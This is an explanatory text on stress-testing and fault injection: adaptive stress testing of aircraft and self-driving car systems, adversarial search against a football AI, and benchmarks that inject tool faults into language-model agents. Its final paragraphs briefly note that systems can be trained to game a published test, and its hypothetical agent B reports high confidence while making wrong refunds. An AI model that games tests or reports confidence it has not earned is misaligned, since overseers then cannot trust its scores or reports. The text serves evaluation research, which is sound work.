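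Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, side by side and rewarded the search for making only one of them fail. From 2,700 starting encounters, the search found 28 flight paths with a near-collision only under ACAS X and 39 with one only under TCAS. A developer could use the same comparison to check whether a software update has introduced a new weakness.

In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) used the method on a simulated car approaching a crosswalk. They ran the search with both MCTS and deep reinforcement learning, and each found collisions in all three scenarios. Deep reinforcement learning needed between 800,000 and one million simulator steps, while MCTS needed between 1.85 million and 1.6 billion, or about 2 to 1,600 times as many.

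In two of the three scenarios, the pedestrian was to blame for walking into the car's path, so the designer had nothing to fix. The other exposed a fault in the car, which ignored pedestrians until they had stepped into the road. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, report that the method tends to find unavoidable failures and to keep finding the same kinds. When they added knowledge about driving to the search, it found more failures, and more varied ones.

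### Accelerated tests of self-driving cars

A tester who wants to know how often a car will crash needs an estimate for ordinary traffic as well as a list of possible crashes. Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, surrounded a self-driving car with simulated traffic based on recorded human driving. At selected moments, a neural network made a nearby vehicle manoeuvre dangerously. They then weighted each crash by

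$$W = \frac{P(x)}{q(x)}$$

where $P(x)$ is the probability of that sequence of events in ordinary traffic and $q(x)$ is its probability in the test. If a dangerous manoeuvre occurs once in 10,000 opportunities on real roads and once in ten in the test, a crash that follows it counts as a thousandth of a crash.

On a simulated two-lane highway, where each test covered 400 metres, the car crashed about once in 6.3 million ordinary tests and once in 310 accelerated ones. Estimating the crash rate to within about 30% took 190 million ordinary tests but an average of 91,000 accelerated ones, about 2,100 times fewer. At a simulated roundabout, the number of tests needed fell from 8.9 million to 3,760. Across all experiments, Feng and colleagues report speed-ups of 1,000 to 100,000 times. They also tested a real car on two test tracks, where it reacted to virtual traffic.

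Training the network was difficult because most driving contains no danger to learn from. In one experiment, a network trained on only the critical 0.7% of time steps learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the steps did not. However, causing more crashes does not guarantee a better estimate of the crash rate. When the network trained on data from its own latest behaviour, it caused more crashes, but the weighted estimate was too low.

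The weighting makes the estimate accurate for the simulated traffic, which may still lack important events. If the traffic model assigns zero probability to another car throwing a pedestrian into the lane, as in the Cruise crash, weighting cannot make the estimate account for it. A crash rate also does not measure what the car does after the impact.

### Football positions that defeat a trained team

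Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, introduced MADRID, which keeps its collection of failures varied by storing a separate record for each part of the problem. They used it on TiZero, a program that had trained for 45 days to play simulated 11-a-side football. They divided the pitch into 160 areas and chose 51 comparison teams, of which 48 were versions saved during TiZero's training and three were simple built-in bots. The search repeats four steps:

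1. Take a stored starting position and its comparison team.
2. Move the players and the ball slightly at random.
3. From the new position, play the comparison team against TiZero and TiZero against itself, four times each.
4. Subtract TiZero's average result from the comparison team's. Store the position if this difference is the largest so far for that team with the ball in that area.

This difference is an estimate of regret, as in environment generation, so it is zero for a hopeless position. TiZero did better than the comparison teams on random positions. But in about 90% of the positions that MADRID found, a nominally weaker team did better than TiZero, and in about 70% it scored against TiZero within 128 time steps (a full match lasts 3,000).

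In these positions, TiZero passed to players who were clearly offside, shot into its own goal, and failed to tackle opponents who moved slowly with the ball. An average score against ordinary opponents would not have revealed these errors. But the search can place all the players freely, so some of these positions may never arise in a real match. Samvelyan and colleagues also kept the highest of many noisy results, each based on only four repetitions, which probably makes TiZero look somewhat worse than it is. Replaying the stored positions would correct for that.

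### Faults at chosen points in a tool-using task

Testers can give a language-model agent a surprising input by changing what a tool returns. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes ToolMaze, a test with 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools. Each task runs once with working tools and once with each of four faults. A fault either produces an error message or returns a plausible but wrong result, and it either disappears after one call or persists.

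The fault always occurs at a chosen point in the task, and every model receives the same faulty response. Some tasks offer several tools for the same purpose, so an agent might avoid the fault by luck. In those tasks, ToolMaze makes whichever tool the agent calls first fail. Because the designers listed every valid route to the answer, they could also calculate the cost of recovery:

$$\text{cost} = 1 - \frac{c^*}{\max(c, c^*)} \times \text{success}$$

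Here $c^*$ is the fewest calls that could finish the task after the fault, $c$ is the number the agent made, and success is 1 if the agent finished and 0 if it didn't. An agent that needed four calls and made eight has a cost of 0.5, and one that never finished has a cost of 1.

The nine models tested included GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are older than the strongest models of late 2026. The table shows how often, on average, the models responded correctly to the fault after being warned that tools might fail.

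| | Error message | Plausible but wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| Fault disappears after one call | 81% | 28% |
| Fault persists | 38% | 18% |

Agents' average recovery rate was 37 percentage points lower when the fault produced no error message. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks with working tools. After a plausible wrong result, it completed only about 6% without the warning and 25% to 28% with it. ToolMaze gave the warning only in runs with faults, so it could not measure whether the warning also makes agents distrust correct results.

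Across the six open models, a tenfold increase in size went with a gain of 17.9 percentage points in tasks completed without faults but only 4.9 points in recovery. This comparison is at most suggestive, because the models came from several developers and differed in much more than size.

### The same tasks with working and failing tools

Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, made a cleaner comparison of size, using two open models from the same family, gpt-oss, with 20 and 120 billion parameters. Each model ran 25 tasks three times in each of three agent frameworks, the software that passes messages between the model and its tools. Every combination ran with a direct connection to the tools, through the fault injector with faults switched off, and through the injector with faults switched on, for 1,350 runs in all. The runs through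 the injector with faults switched off showed that the injector itself did no measurable harm.

The mix of faults was based on 57,240 discussion threads from public software projects that provide such tools. About 71% of the faults were error messages, 19% were silent changes to the data, and 10% were delays or missing replies. The average task score, assigned by another model, fell 60%, from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10.

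The larger model was not measurably more fault-tolerant. In runs with faults, it completed 91.1%, compared with 95.6% for the smaller model, but about half of that gap was also present without faults. The two models kept almost the same share of their normal score, with an estimated difference of −0.009 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to 0.37). The interval is wide enough that either model could have a moderate advantage, so the experiment is better evidence that size does not guarantee fault tolerance than that size has no effect.

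The 60% drop doesn't measure how badly the agents responded, because most faults persisted for the rest of the run and may have made some tasks impossible. Agents that made more tool calls encountered more faults, with an average of 8.6 per run in one framework and 1.8 in another. No fault occurred in 12% of the runs, partly because some agents never called a tool. One agent converted units from memory and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task, although the judge gave it only 1.2 for tool use. A test like ToolMaze, which has one fault at a fixed point, avoids most of these problems.

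### One fault at a chosen step

Suppose two agents, A and B, each process 50 refunds in foreign currencies, one per step. Each step earns up to 100 points for refunding the right amount, working quickly and giving a clear explanation. Both agents use a tool that looks up exchange rates, and both have a slower backup tool.

The tester runs an agent for 20 steps, saves its complete state, and continues from two copies. One copy runs normally, while in the other the exchange-rate tool returns wrong rates from step 21 to step 24 and then works again. Because both copies share a history, differences between tasks largely cancel out. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the paired runs have a correlation of 0.8, 40 pairs measure the average drop in score as precisely as 200 separate runs in each condition.

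The tester should also continue some clean runs twice from the same point, because a language model's results vary even without a fault, as they did in Kraishan's trials. A fault is a likely cause of a loss only if the loss is larger than the difference between two clean copies.

Agent A normally scores 90 per step. It looks up a rate for each refund, and after two wrong refunds it finds the third rate implausible and switches to the backup. It scores 40, 40, 60 and 70 during the fault, then returns to 90. Agent B normally scores 96. It looks up rates only at steps 1, 21 and 41 and saves them, so it uses the wrong rates for 12 refunds and scores 36 on each. A customer's complaint prompts it to check at step 33, where it scores 66, and it returns to 96 at step 34.

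A averages 90 in clean runs and 87 with the fault, and B averages 96 and 81. A test with equal numbers of both would give each agent 88.5. Separate measures distinguish them:

| Measure | Definition | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | Steps from the fault until the agent treats something as wrong | 2 | 12 |
| Depth of the drop | Largest loss on any step, compared with the clean run | 50 points | 60 points |
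| Recovery time | Steps from detection until the score stays within 5 points of the clean run | 2 | 1 |
| Relative final score | Average with the fault divided by the clean average | 97% | 84% |
| Harm | Money overpaid, at $30 per wrong refund | $60 | $360 |
| Confidence error | Defined below, for steps 21 to 40 | 0.11 | 0.55 |

B recovers faster than A once it detects the fault, so B's developer should work on detection, since more training in recovery would help little. Harm should be measured separately because a good score on later refunds does not recover money already paid out.

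For the confidence error, each agent reports a probability $c_t$ that its refund at step $t$ is correct. The outcome $y_t$ is 1 if the refund was correct and 0 if it was wrong. Over $m$ steps, the error is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_t (c_t - y_t)^2$$

Both agents normally report 95%, and they report 60% while dealing with the fault. B's 12 confident mistakes raise its error to 0.55. An agent that always reported 50% would have an error of 0.25, so a supervisor would do better to ignore B's reports during these steps.

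The tester then repeats the experiment with longer and shorter faults to check whether losses stay in proportion to the disturbance.

| Length of the fault | Points A loses | Points B loses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 50 | 750 |
| 2 steps | 100 | 750 |
| 4 steps | 150 | 750 |
| 8 steps | 230 | 750 |

A loses more points the longer the fault lasts. B loses 750 points even if the tool is wrong for only one step, which is the pattern of a collapse. During the longest fault, A scores 70 on most steps because the backup tool is slow. If no agent could do better with that tool, A has recovered as far as possible, and the tester should compare its score with 70 instead of 90.

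The timing of the fault matters as much as its length. A one-step fault at step 22 would not have harmed B, because B would already have saved the correct rate. A fault this short reveals the weakness at only three of the 50 steps, so the tester should also vary the step. Averaging over all those steps would again hide the collapse, so the results should include the share of runs with a large and lasting loss. Even if 40 faults cause no collapse, that share could still be as high as about 7%.

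### Faults that the tester did not choose

Results depend heavily on the mix of faults. If an agent collapses after 2% of error messages and 20% of silent faults, its overall collapse rate is 3.8% when a tenth of the faults are silent and 11% when half are. Reporting the two rates separately lets users apply the mix they expect. Even a mix based on real reports can mislead. Iannillo and colleagues point out that public threads over-represent persistent faults, which are easier to reproduce. Only 9 of the 1,905 faults in their experiment were temporary or intermittent, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about brief disruptions.

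Tests with random faults also miss weaknesses that somebody could exploit deliberately, as the adversarial policies did with KataGo's weakness with rings of stones. The $3/n$ rule doesn't cover such attacks, because it holds only when future surprises come from the same source as the tested ones. A system that strangers will use needs testing with both random faults, to estimate how often it fails by accident, and a trained adversary, to look for failures that someone could cause deliberately.

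Developers can also train a system on the test, intentionally or not. For instance, KataGo's training on rings stopped the original adversary but not later ones. ToolMaze's fixed responses make comparisons between models fair, but a developer could train an agent to recognise them. A tester can check for this by keeping some types of fault secret and changing them for each new version. If the agent gets better at recovering from the published faults but not from the secret ones, it has learned the test.
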